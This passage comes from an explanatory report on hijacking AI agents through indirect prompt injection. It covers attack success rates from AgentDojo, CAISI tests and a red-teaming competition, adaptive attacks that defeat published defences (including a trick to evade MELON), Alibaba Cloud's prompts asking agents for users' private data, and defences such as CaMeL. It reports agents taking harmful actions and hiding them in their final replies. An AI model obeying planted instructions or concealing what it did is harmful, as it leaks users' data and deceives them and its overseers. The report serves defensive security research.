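This answers the objection but changes what the rule means. On Ayzenberg's reading, the forum agent has B because the company's public account matters, and C because it can post there. One tool supplies both properties, and untrusted posts supply the third. So for harmful actions the rule has two conditions, untrusted input and authority over something important, which is close to what Willison was asking for. Three conditions still make sense for theft, where reading private data and sending it out are separate abilities.

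The reply also depends heavily on the developer's judgment of which systems matter. Cline's agent worked on a temporary machine with read-only access to the source code, but the shared cache connected it to the job that published Cline's software. A developer looking at the agent's permissions might well have decided that it lacked B. Someone applying the rule would have reached the right answer only if they already knew about the cache connection.

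Ayzenberg judged what matters by the security of the agent's user, which leaves out harm to other people. Meta's research assistant can send many requests to arbitrary web addresses and fill in forms. If planted text led it to submit hundreds of false complaints about a restaurant, the restaurant would be harmed, but the user's data and accounts would be fine. Meta does warn that satisfying the rule isn't enough to protect against other problems with agents, including spam, and that the rule supplements least privilege, the practice of giving a program only the access its task needs.

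### Attacks that combine theft and action

The NIST taxonomy from the first section (Vassilev et al., 2025) sorts attacks by what the attacker achieves. It lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, with the same identification code each time. Text that leads a model to treat its search tool as forbidden is an availability attack. Hijacking an agent so that it performs the attacker's task "instead of (or in addition to)" the user's is an integrity attack. Getting an email program's model to forward messages to the attacker is a privacy attack.

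The last two categories overlap. Forwarding a message is an action, so an agent that does it on an attacker's instructions counts as hijacked under CAISI's definition. The email that sends out the user's bank statements therefore belongs in both categories. It breaks the trust rule when the stranger's text triggers the send tool, and the secrecy rule when the statements reach the attacker. The catalogue also describes "a blend of integrity and privacy attacks" in which planted text gets a model to collect information from the user and then leak it. In one demonstration, the model persuaded the user to reveal their name.

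EchoLeak, by contrast, fits almost entirely under privacy. The attacker controlled part of Copilot's answer, but only to extract data.

A leak can also let an attacker act without the agent. Willison imagines an attacker who gets an email assistant to forward password-reset messages and delete the originals. The messages matter mainly because the attacker can use them to take over the user's accounts. After that, the attacker no longer needs the assistant, so removing its send tool would be too late.

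The Cline compromise probably went back and forth between the two. If the reconstruction is right, planted text first caused an action, the command on the temporary machine. That led to a leak of the publishing tokens, and the leak led to another action, the unauthorised release. (The NIST catalogue is older than the incident, but on its terms this would be an integrity attack, then a privacy attack, then a second integrity attack with different victims.)

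The leak was much harder to detect than the release. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged version 2.3.0 within 14 minutes, partly because someone had published it by hand, while Cline's releases normally came from an automated system. On 11 February, Cline told Khan that it had checked every release since December, found none that was unauthorised and replaced all its tokens. Cline was right about the releases, because nobody had yet published anything with the stolen token. But checking releases could not show whether a token had been stolen, and this one still worked six days later.

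## How often do hijacking attempts succeed?

When Khan tried the attack on a copy of Cline's project, the agent ran the planted command every time. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against the most resistant model. Both figures can be right, because a success rate depends on the model, the attackers' skill, the number of tries they get and what the testers count as a success. A rate reported without those details is of little use to anyone choosing an agent.

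### How AgentDojo works

Many published rates come from AgentDojo, an open-source testing framework by researchers at ETH Zurich, or from tests built on it. AgentDojo simulates office work, travel, banking and the workplace chat service Slack. Each of these four settings has its own simulated tools, so an agent can make a payment without moving real money.

Each test pairs a user task, such as summarising the day's meetings, with an injection task, such as sending a security code to a stranger. A run goes as follows:

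1. The tester plants text that promotes the injection task in something the agent will read on the way, such as the body of an email.
2. The agent receives the user task and works through its usual loop of tool calls.
3. The tester checks whether the agent completed the injection task. If it did, the attack succeeded.
4. The tester checks separately whether the agent completed the user task, because an agent that never did anything would have a perfect security score.

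### CAISI's experiments of January 2025

In January 2025, CAISI published experiments on an agent running the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier AgentDojo results had placed this model among the best at resisting hijacking. Anthropic has replaced it several times since, so the figures are out of date, but they show that two tests of the same model can give different results.

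CAISI's staff first spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding injection tasks for dangers it didn't cover. In one, the agent had to download and run a program from an untrusted address, on an isolated machine that stood in for the user's computer. In others, it had to send all the user's cloud files to a stranger, or email a link that an attacker could control to everyone the user was due to meet. CAISI often got the agent to comply with all three kinds of task.

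The strongest attack already in use succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with the UK's AI Security Institute to develop new attacks against this model. Security researchers call an attack adaptive if it is developed against the specific model or defence under test. The team wrote the attacks using a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on others it had set aside, so an attack couldn't score well just by fitting one task. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker may not need detailed knowledge of the agent's surroundings.

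The same model was used in both measurements. Its resistance to attacks already tried on earlier models did not show how vulnerable it was to people who studied it for weaknesses.

### Five tasks behind one average

CAISI also compared success rates across five injection tasks:

- send a harmless email to a stranger;
- download and run a malicious script;
- send a stranger the user's login code;
- send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is meeting that day;
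- email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and send a ransom demand.

The average success rate was 57%, but individual tasks varied widely in how often they succeeded and how much damage they could do. The script task had a high success rate and would let an attacker launch many other attacks on the user's computer. Attempts to steal large amounts of data succeeded less often, but CAISI argues that developers should still take them seriously because of the consequences.

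A buyer who compares agents only by their average hijacking rate can miss large differences in expected losses. Suppose a tester uses injected instructions to try to make two agents send a harmless email and, in a separate task, run a malicious script. Agent A sends the email in 90% of attempts and runs the script in 10%, while Agent B's rates are the reverse, so both average 50%. If the email costs the user nothing and the script costs $10,000 to clean up, each attempt to get the script run costs Agent A's user $1,000 on average and Agent B's user $9,000.

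### What happens after 25 tries

A model's output varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. CAISI repeated each of the five attacks 25 times and counted how often at least one try succeeded. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

That is a much smaller rise than the 57% would suggest. If every attack had a 57% chance on each try, and the tries were independent, the chance of at least one success in 25 would be

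$$1-(1-0.57)^{25} = 1-0.43^{25} \approx 0.9999999993.$$

An attacker would fail less than once in a billion series of 25. The measured failure rate was one in five, so the attacks can't all have had the same chance. Some must have succeeded nearly every time and others almost never. If $p_i$ is the chance that attack $i$ works on one try, the average after 25 tries is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[1-(1-p_i)^{25}\Big].$$

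Chances of 95%, 90%, 70%, 30% and 0%, for example, average 57% on one try. After 25 tries, the first four attacks have almost certainly worked and the fifth still hasn't, which gives 80%. (These chances are invented to fit the totals. The real variation may lie partly in the user tasks, since the same injection may work better in the middle of one job than another.)

Repeated tries make the biggest difference for attacks with a low but real chance of success. An attack that works 10% of the time looks weak in a single test, but it would succeed at least once in 25 independent tries about 93% of the time. An attacker who can send the same email every week gets 25 tries in about half a year.

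### The competition: 272,000 attempts on 13 models

Dziemian and colleagues published much larger figures in March 2026. Their competition offered $40,000 in prizes, and 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and revise the text before submitting it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of all attempts, or 12.8% of those submitted.

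Every model was hijacked at least once. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, followed by two other Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. They succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Agents that called tools for work such as shopping or finance were hijacked most often, in 4.8% of attempts, compared with 3.1% for agents that operated a screen and 2.5% for coding agents.

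Success rates are higher when counted by scenario. Participants hijacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The per-model results exclude another four scenarios, which came from a preliminary round. The rate per attempt helps a company estimate how many attacks will get through, while the rate per scenario is more useful for judging whether a determined attacker could get its agent to do one particular thing.

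These rates also leave out some hijackings. In most scenarios, as in the example with the deadline email, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply hid what it had done. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those cases, which gives roughly its 8.5% rate. Opus 4.5 concealed the harmful action in only 23.7% of the cases where it took it, so its 0.5% rate implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts. CAISI's definition of hijacking doesn't require concealment, so 2% is the better estimate under that definition.

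### Are the competition's rates too high or too low?

Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound because participants knew more than attackers usually would, but that reasoning leaves out skill. The 272,000 attempts include first drafts, experiments and the work of beginners, all of which lower the rate. A few participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. One person's family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A criminal with a copy of those attacks could expect to do better than the average participant, at least until developers trained their models to resist them.

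The organisers also turned off extended reasoning for most of the models, to make the comparison fair to models without that feature. This may have made some of them easier to hijack. When the organisers later reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, the attacks worked 30% of the time on a version of Kimi K2 that reasons before it answers and 35% of the time on the version that doesn't. One pair of models is weak evidence, and Dziemian and colleagues plan to test the question properly in a later round.

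In the reruns, the 44 attacks in the set that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses might therefore do best to practise on the most resistant one.

A model's general ability was a poor guide to its security. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but attackers succeeded against Gemini almost twice as often. Across all the models, the correlation between science scores and attack success was weak and not statistically significant. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI recommends that people choosing a model compare how often attacks succeed against each one, because the differences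 are large and ability alone doesn't predict them.

### What 0.5% means over 200 tries

A rate of 0.5% sounds safe, but an attacker may get many tries. If each had an independent 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one success in 200 would be

$$1-(1-0.005)^{200} = 1-0.995^{200} \approx 0.63.$$

At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, eight tries would be enough for an even chance.

Real attempts are not independent. In the competition, participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they should have broken about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke 35%. The comparison is rough because participants didn't spread their attempts evenly. As in CAISI's experiment, the average combines cases where an attack has a fair chance with others where it has almost none and repeating it helps little.

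Once an attacker finds a text that works, its chance of working again is much higher than 0.5%. When the organisers reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Attackers can also learn from failures, which would make later attempts more likely to succeed, but a company that notices the failures can block the sender. In the competition, successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants as a group neither ran out of ideas nor became much more efficient.

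It is better to measure the success rate over repeated tries than to calculate it from a single-try rate. Anthropic did this in a system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) released on 5 February 2026. According to VentureBeat, one attack on an agent that operated a screen succeeded on 17.8% of first tries when the agent had no extra safeguards. By the 200th try, 78.6% had succeeded without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the tries had been independent, a 17.8% rate would have made success practically certain well before the 200th.

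### Newer models and old attacks

The models in the competition are now about a year old, and many newer ones do far better on AgentDojo. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI company Reflection, compares 11 models that anyone can download. Reflection used its own scaffolding to put each model through 949 attacked runs on tests based on AgentDojo and 560 on tests based on a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. The table gives results for seven of the models without any added defence.

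| Model | Attack success, AgentDojo-based | Attack success, AgentDyn-based | User tasks completed with no attack, AgentDojo-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 93.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.2% | 4.6% | 60.8% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 17.0% | 89.7% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 3.6% | 87.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 38.6% | 75.3% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 45.4% | 83.5% |

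Two of the low attack success rates can be misleading. Muse Glimmer looks as safe as Beam on one set of tests, but attacks on it succeed almost five times as often on the other. Even without attacks, Nemotron 3 Ultra completed only 61% of its user tasks on the first set and 22% on the second. Reflection notes that the model's low attack success rate is partly due to its failure to act at all.

An attack can also do damage without achieving the attacker's goal. Under attack, Inkling 1T completed 51.2% of user tasks on the AgentDojo-based tests, down from 83.5% without an attack. The Kimi and DeepSeek models in the table lost only two or three percentage points.

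The main limit is that every run used the same message, AgentDojo's default attack, which posed as the user and asked the agent to do the attacker's task first. Nobody adapted it to any of the models, so a score of 0.0% shows only that a model resisted one well-known attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did well against known attacks before CAISI wrote new ones for it.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* also includes a harder test. Reflection hired Gray Swan, the security company that hosts the competition, to attack Beam with an automated attacker called Shade. Gray Swan chose 85 situations from real work by coding agents and personal assistants, and Shade could make up to 200 attempts in each. Individual attempts rarely worked, but with enough of them Shade found a successful attack in most of the situations. Shade had been trained against Claude models, so it may have been less effective than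 an attacker trained against Beam.

Two tests of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, produced very different results. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that Anthropic hired an outside firm to test the agent in a mode that replaces the user's approval with an automatic check. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for the same mode that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. According to Heaton, Rehberger never told the model to do anything harmful, so the attack stretches CAISI's definition of hijacking, which requires malicious instructions, though the harm to the user would have been the same.

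### The newest commercial models

Gray Swan has run further rounds of the competition in early 2026, April, June, July and August, and developers now include its tests in their system cards. The Decoder reports results from one Gray Swan benchmark in which attackers had 15 attempts. They succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.8% against Claude Fable 5, 2.6% against Claude Mythos 5 and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so the 0.2-point gap between them probably means little.

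These figures are not directly comparable with Opus 4.5's 0.5%, because the competition's rate is per attempt and includes many clumsy attempts, whereas the benchmark rate covers 15 attempts. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% on one benchmark within a few months is better evidence of progress.

Hijacking attempts against Opus 5 also failed in all 129 scenarios for agents that browse the web. Even leaving aside attacks like Rehberger's, 129 scenarios is a small sample. If each scenario counted as one independent trial, a model with a true hijacking rate of 2.3% would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of resisting every attempt.

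How resistant a model appears to hijacking can depend on the test. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark but was broadly comparable to its predecessors in resisting attacks on agents overall. Digital Applied (2026) cites more favourable coding tests from the same release, in which adaptive attacks, given 200 attempts per scenario, succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. But outside researchers at Simula wrote in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic disclosed this under a headline that made it easy to miss. (CAISS is not the US centre CAISI.) These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a model can improve on one test and get worse on another. A developer can still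 influence how safe its product looks by choosing which result to present first.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), published in July, reports that the company's latest models had saturated common tests of robustness, scoring so close to perfect that the tests no longer revealed much, so OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to find new attacks. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. The failure rate for indirect injections, the one that matters for hijacking, was therefore 2.87%, or 287 times the 0.01% rate for direct injections.

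There is evidence that attacks on Gemini 4 can work, but no comparable success rate. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, includes successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor calls it the only known benchmark with successful attacks on the model. If so, the model has resisted the attacks in every other known benchmark, which is impressive. PromptArmor works in AI security and has an interest in showing that its tests find what others miss.

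Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are newer than the models with figures here, and their rates may differ.

### From success rates to hijackings

Test results alone can't show how many agents attackers hijack each day. That also depends on how often agents read planted text. If an agent reads $N$ outside items a day, a share $q$ of them contains an attack, and each attack succeeds with probability $p$, the expected number of hijackings a day is

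$$N \times q \times p.$$

If a mailbox agent reads 1,000 messages a day, one in 10,000 messages contains an attack, and 0.5% of attacks succeed, its user can expect about one hijacking every five and a half years. With a million such users, attackers would hijack about 500 agents a day. Dziemian and colleagues also point out that low rates still matter when agents process thousands of outside inputs daily.

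The competition and the system cards provide estimates of $p$ under test conditions. The value of $q$ in this example is a guess, and the public evidence about real attacks still consists mostly of individual discoveries.

### Planted text on the open web

Some attackers are already trying to make money from agents. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found live websites with hidden text designed to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments. The attempt closely fits CAISI's definition of hijacking, because an agent that complied would move money. But finding these sites doesn't show that any agent made a payment. To show that, investigators would have to connect a payment with an agent's visit to one of the pages.

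A month later, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against agents. These tools could quickly raise the number of attempts, because people who couldn't write an attack themselves can use them. They are evidence of what criminals expect to be worthwhile, which may differ from what has worked.

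Hackers have also used planted text in a real operation, though for another purpose. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a hacking group that put a prompt injection in a malicious script to disrupt the AI software that security analysts use to examine suspicious code. This probably isn't hijacking, because the group wasn't trying to get an agent to carry out a task. It shows, however, that a group with real victims considers prompt injection worth including in its malware.

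At least one count from the web exists, but it covers openings for attack rather than successful attacks. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported on 30 August that researchers had found 120 domains with references to unregistered names in their llms.txt files, which websites provide as guides for AI systems. An attacker can register one of these names and put malicious code there, and an agent that follows the site's guide may install it. The attacker doesn't have to write any instructions, because the website's owner has already written them.

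According to TechRadar's headline, well-known agents also installed suspicious code inside corporate networks. This is stronger evidence than a planted page because it concerns what agents did on real companies' machines, but installing code doesn't necessarily cause harm. We also can't calculate a success rate from the 120 domains without knowing how many agents read those files and what they did next.

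The Cline compromise remains the clearest case of actual consequences, although the evidence that an attacker hijacked Cline's agent is circumstantial.

### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to visiting agents

In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese provider of computing services, admitted sending instructions to other people's AI agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer was using an agent with the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal use, requests to several services began to fail. Some returned English text addressed to the agent instead of the usual answer.

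The text asked the agent to send back information that the requests didn't need:

- the computer's login name, its public internet address and the email address attached to the developer's code;
- the name of the agent and its model;
- the address of the project's code;
- the agent's task, its operating instructions and limits, and the tools it could use.

The developer supplied none of this and posted about it on a Chinese forum. Alibaba Cloud replied on 2 December that the text was a security measure. It said a user's agent had made requests at a high rate, which triggered a rule that blocked them and asked for details of the environment where the task was running. The company wanted to distinguish suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use, it said. It promised to stop sending such prompts and to take countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use.

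There is good evidence that the text came from Alibaba Cloud, even apart from the company's admission. The developer repeated the requests with a separate program and confirmed that the server had a valid certificate for the company's own domain. The text also appeared in a program other than the official tool, but only when the request carried that tool's exact identifying string. Another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour. The company blamed a high rate of requests, which doesn't explain why a single request could bring the text back. The Hacker News suggests that the earlier hour of heavy use may have left some trace, but this is unconfirmed.

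This was indirect prompt injection, because the instructions arrived in a tool result and neither the user nor the agent's operator had written them. An agent that obeyed would have sent private data to an outside address, which is the data theft described in the previous section. It would also count as hijacking only if CAISI's term "attacker" covers a company protecting its own service. The developer had good reason to trust the source, since the tool and the server belonged to the provider whose services the agent was using.

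No published evidence shows that any agent sent the data, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any. The developer found the text because ordinary requests had stopped working. If another user's agent had answered the prompt and then reported only that a request had failed, that user might never have known.

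## What must defenders do differently when a system can act?

When planted text leads an airline's support bot to write a false refund link, the harm depends on a customer reading the answer and acting on it. The airline's software can intervene before the answer appears on screen by removing links to unknown sites or comparing the advice with the official refund page.

For an agent, a check on the final message comes too late, because the scaffolding has already run the tool calls. The last chance to intervene is inside the agent loop, after the model outputs a tool call and before the scaffolding runs it. If $a$ is the proposed action and $c$ is the context, a defender can add a guard $g$ at that point with three possible outputs:

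$$g(a,c) \in \{\text{allow},\ \text{ask a person},\ \text{deny}\}.$$

If the guard is another language model that reads the whole context, the attacker's text may mislead it as well as the agent. A planted email's wording can't change the guard's decision if the guard applies a fixed rule to the proposed action, such as a list of accounts the agent may pay. Defenders can also try to make bad proposals rarer by training the agent's model and screening what it reads.

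### Training models and screening text

Developers train models to rank instructions by source. The models learn from examples to follow the developer and the user, and to treat a command inside a document as part of the document. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this training from defences that leave the model unchanged and change its input. Software can mark text by source, repeat the user's request after the untrusted text, or delete sentences that look like planted instructions. It can also run a detector, usually a smaller model that labels text as safe or unsafe.

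Companies often combine these methods. Anthropic told CAISI that it trains its models to resist injection, runs classifiers on their input, output and internal activity, and has its products ask users for permission as a further check. The training and the classifiers depend on patterns a model has learned, so an attacker can look for text that falls outside those patterns.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

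In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested how easily attackers can find such text. They adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

Nasr and colleagues ran automated attacks in a loop. A program proposed a text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. In one version, a language model rewrote the most successful texts, and the program kept the best of the new ones. Another version used reinforcement learning to train a model to write better attacks. A third used the target model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 human attackers.

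| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| | RPO (against jailbreaks) | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
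| Hidden tests | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Older attacks had succeeded only 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, and as rarely as 1% against the two prompt defences at the top of the table. CAISI found a similar gap between older and new attacks when it wrote new ones for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

An attacker who knows how a defence works can exploit its design. MELON, for example, runs the model twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON flags the call as the result of planted text. An attacker can evade this check by planting an instruction to take the harmful action only when the model isn't summarising. The harmful call then appears only in the first run, so MELON doesn't flag it.

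On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the human attackers as a group succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

These rates don't measure everyday risk, because the attackers had plenty of computing power and the search attack used each detector's confidence score, which someone emailing a company would rarely see. Nasr and colleagues chose such strong attackers because they don't consider a defence secure if a day on rented computers can break it. They still see some value in detectors for stopping crude attacks.

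None of the 12 defences works by preventing untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. Five of the researchers had also helped design CaMeL, the best-known system that works this way.

### Existing security practice, adapted

If some attacks will get past the model, defenders have to limit what a hijacked agent can do. Much of the advice on this is older than language models. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-5) summarises the replies to CAISI's January questions. Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that these concerns hold back adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

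CAISI received more than 500 responses, according to *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026), slides from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. NIST plans to use the responses in an overlay for agents, a version of its general catalogue of security controls tailored to one kind of system. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists least privilege, agent identities with limited credentials, and a policy layer that enforces fixed rules among the most frequent requests.

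Least privilege has to be adapted for agents because the access they need varies with each request. A payroll program always uses the same few files, but nobody knows in advance which emails a mailbox agent will have to read. Developers can still limit what each tool can do. Anthropic points out that an agent that makes payments may not need the ability to pay arbitrary recipients. If the mailbox agent can pay only suppliers the user has stored, a planted email can't send the $900 to an attacker's account, though it might still get the agent to pay the real supplier twice.

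Sandboxes similarly limit everything the agent runs by restricting which files and network addresses it can reach. Anthropic emphasizes outgoing connections, because stolen data has to leave through one. A strict sandbox also lets the agent work with fewer interruptions, because its mistakes can do less damage outside the sandbox.

These limits depend on the defender knowing which systems are connected. Cline's agent had no permission to publish software, but it shared a cache with a job that did. Many organisations haven't yet set adequate limits. M3AAWG, an industry group that includes internet, email and hosting providers, told NIST that it sees agents with "far too much access with insufficient containment".

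### A separate identity for each agent

If an agent signs in with its user's password, it has all the user's rights, and the logs can't show whether the user or the agent acted. The user can cut the agent off only by changing the password. If the mailbox agent had its own credential, it could be allowed only to read mail and pay saved suppliers, and only until Friday evening. The bank's records would show that the agent made the payment, and the user could cancel the agent's access without changing the password.

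NIST began work on this in February with NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper on applying existing identity standards to agents. Its questions also covered audit records and preventing prompt injection, according to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity authorization standards* (2026). In November, Galluzzo reported in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) that the paper had drawn more than 600 formal responses. One set of comments, described in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, included a request for a way to authorise an agent for a specific task without exposing the user's main credentials.

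NIST has since started a series of blog posts on the subject. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation. Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI* describes the problem as knowing who took an action, on whose authority and for what period, and being able to prove it afterwards. In October, Booth (2026) followed with a post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, but none of these documents is a standard.

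A separate identity gives a hijacked agent less authority to misuse and lets investigators trace what it did, but it doesn't prevent hijacking. The agent is still a confused deputy, because it presents a valid credential and requests something it has permission to do.

### CaMeL and the file for Bob

A fixed list of recipients works for paying suppliers, but a general assistant sometimes has to write to someone new. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, bases the decision on where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Suppose an attacker has planted text in those notes:

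1. A "privileged" model receives the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. It fetches the notes and attaches labels that record where they came from and who may read them.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the notes and returns the name and the address. If the planted text tells it to delete the user's files, nothing happens, because this model has no tools and the privileged model never sees the text.
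4. The planted text may still get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted because it came from the notes.
5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter checks a rule, for example that the recipient must be someone the user trusts. If the address is unknown, it blocks the email or asks the user.

Willison had proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023, but without the labels and the rule. In that version, the attacker in step 4 would have received the document.

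In an ordinary agent, the model chooses each action from the whole context, so $a_i = T_{\text{LLM}}(p, u, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$, where $p$ is the system prompt, $u$ is the user's request and each $r$ is a tool result. CaMeL has the model write a plan $\pi$ before there are any results:

$$\pi = T_{\text{LLM}}(p,u), \qquad a_i = \pi_i(r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}).$$

An attacker who controls a tool result can change a value in the plan but can't add a step to it. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, a term from older work on software security. The rule in step 5 separately protects the values.

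Plans with branches leave the attacker some influence. If a plan pays an invoice when it is overdue and files it otherwise, a false due date can trigger the payment. The problem is harder for agents that operate a screen, because they constantly have to react to what appears there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style system that had trouble telling forged cookie banners from real ones, even with two extra models checking the page. A stricter check blocked more harmless tasks.

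CaMeL also doesn't guarantee a truthful answer. In the email-triage scenario, the user asked only for a list of urgent emails, so the plan would contain no step that marks a message as read. But the quarantined model would still read the attacker's email and might leave the deadline out of its summary. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists manipulated output as one of the design's three main gaps. Another is that CaMeL treats the user's first prompt as trusted, which matters if the user pastes in text someone else wrote.

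### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL fails at some harmless tasks because the privileged model has to plan without seeing the data. A request such as "do what the supplier's email asks" gives it almost nothing to plan from. Even on simpler tasks, the program it writes has to process tool results whose format it hasn't seen, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output.

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task performance vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks with "comparable task performance". *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports an AgentDojo test in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw. The test ran CaMeL through an adapter, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

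Some of the disagreement comes from how testers configure CaMeL. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's data rules halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completes. Peters-Gill and colleagues left those rules off, and CaMeL's completion rate was still 21.6 percentage points lower on AssetOpsBench, a test in which several agents work together. The loss was smaller, at 13.4 points, for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so better models may make the design more practical.

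Leaving the rules off removes the protection in step 5, so in the Bob example the attacker's address would go straight into the send tool. A low attack success rate without the rules therefore doesn't show that CaMeL would have stopped this attack. A buyer who wants that protection needs the task completion figures with the rules on.

The rules can also have gaps. Garby and colleagues found a way for a program running in CaMeL to reveal whether a bank balance exceeds a certain amount. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a secret causes the program to change it, but not when the secret causes the program to leave it unchanged, even though the unchanged value reveals just as much. They built their own system, Randori, on rules with machine-checked proofs. Randori completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its rules, and attacks failed in all but two of 1,296 runs.

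### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL protects a single agent, but the protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up an orchestrator that delegates work to a database agent and a messaging agent, and protected each of the three with CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a coworker a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

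The orchestrator and the database agent treated the database text as untrusted, and their plans didn't change. But the orchestrator included the summary in its message to the messaging agent, whose privileged model treats such messages as user instructions. The messaging agent sent the summary to Julie and emailed it to the attacker. Anthropic had warned CAISI about this type of failure in March, noting that a parent agent is likely to trust a sub-agent's output more than raw tool results.

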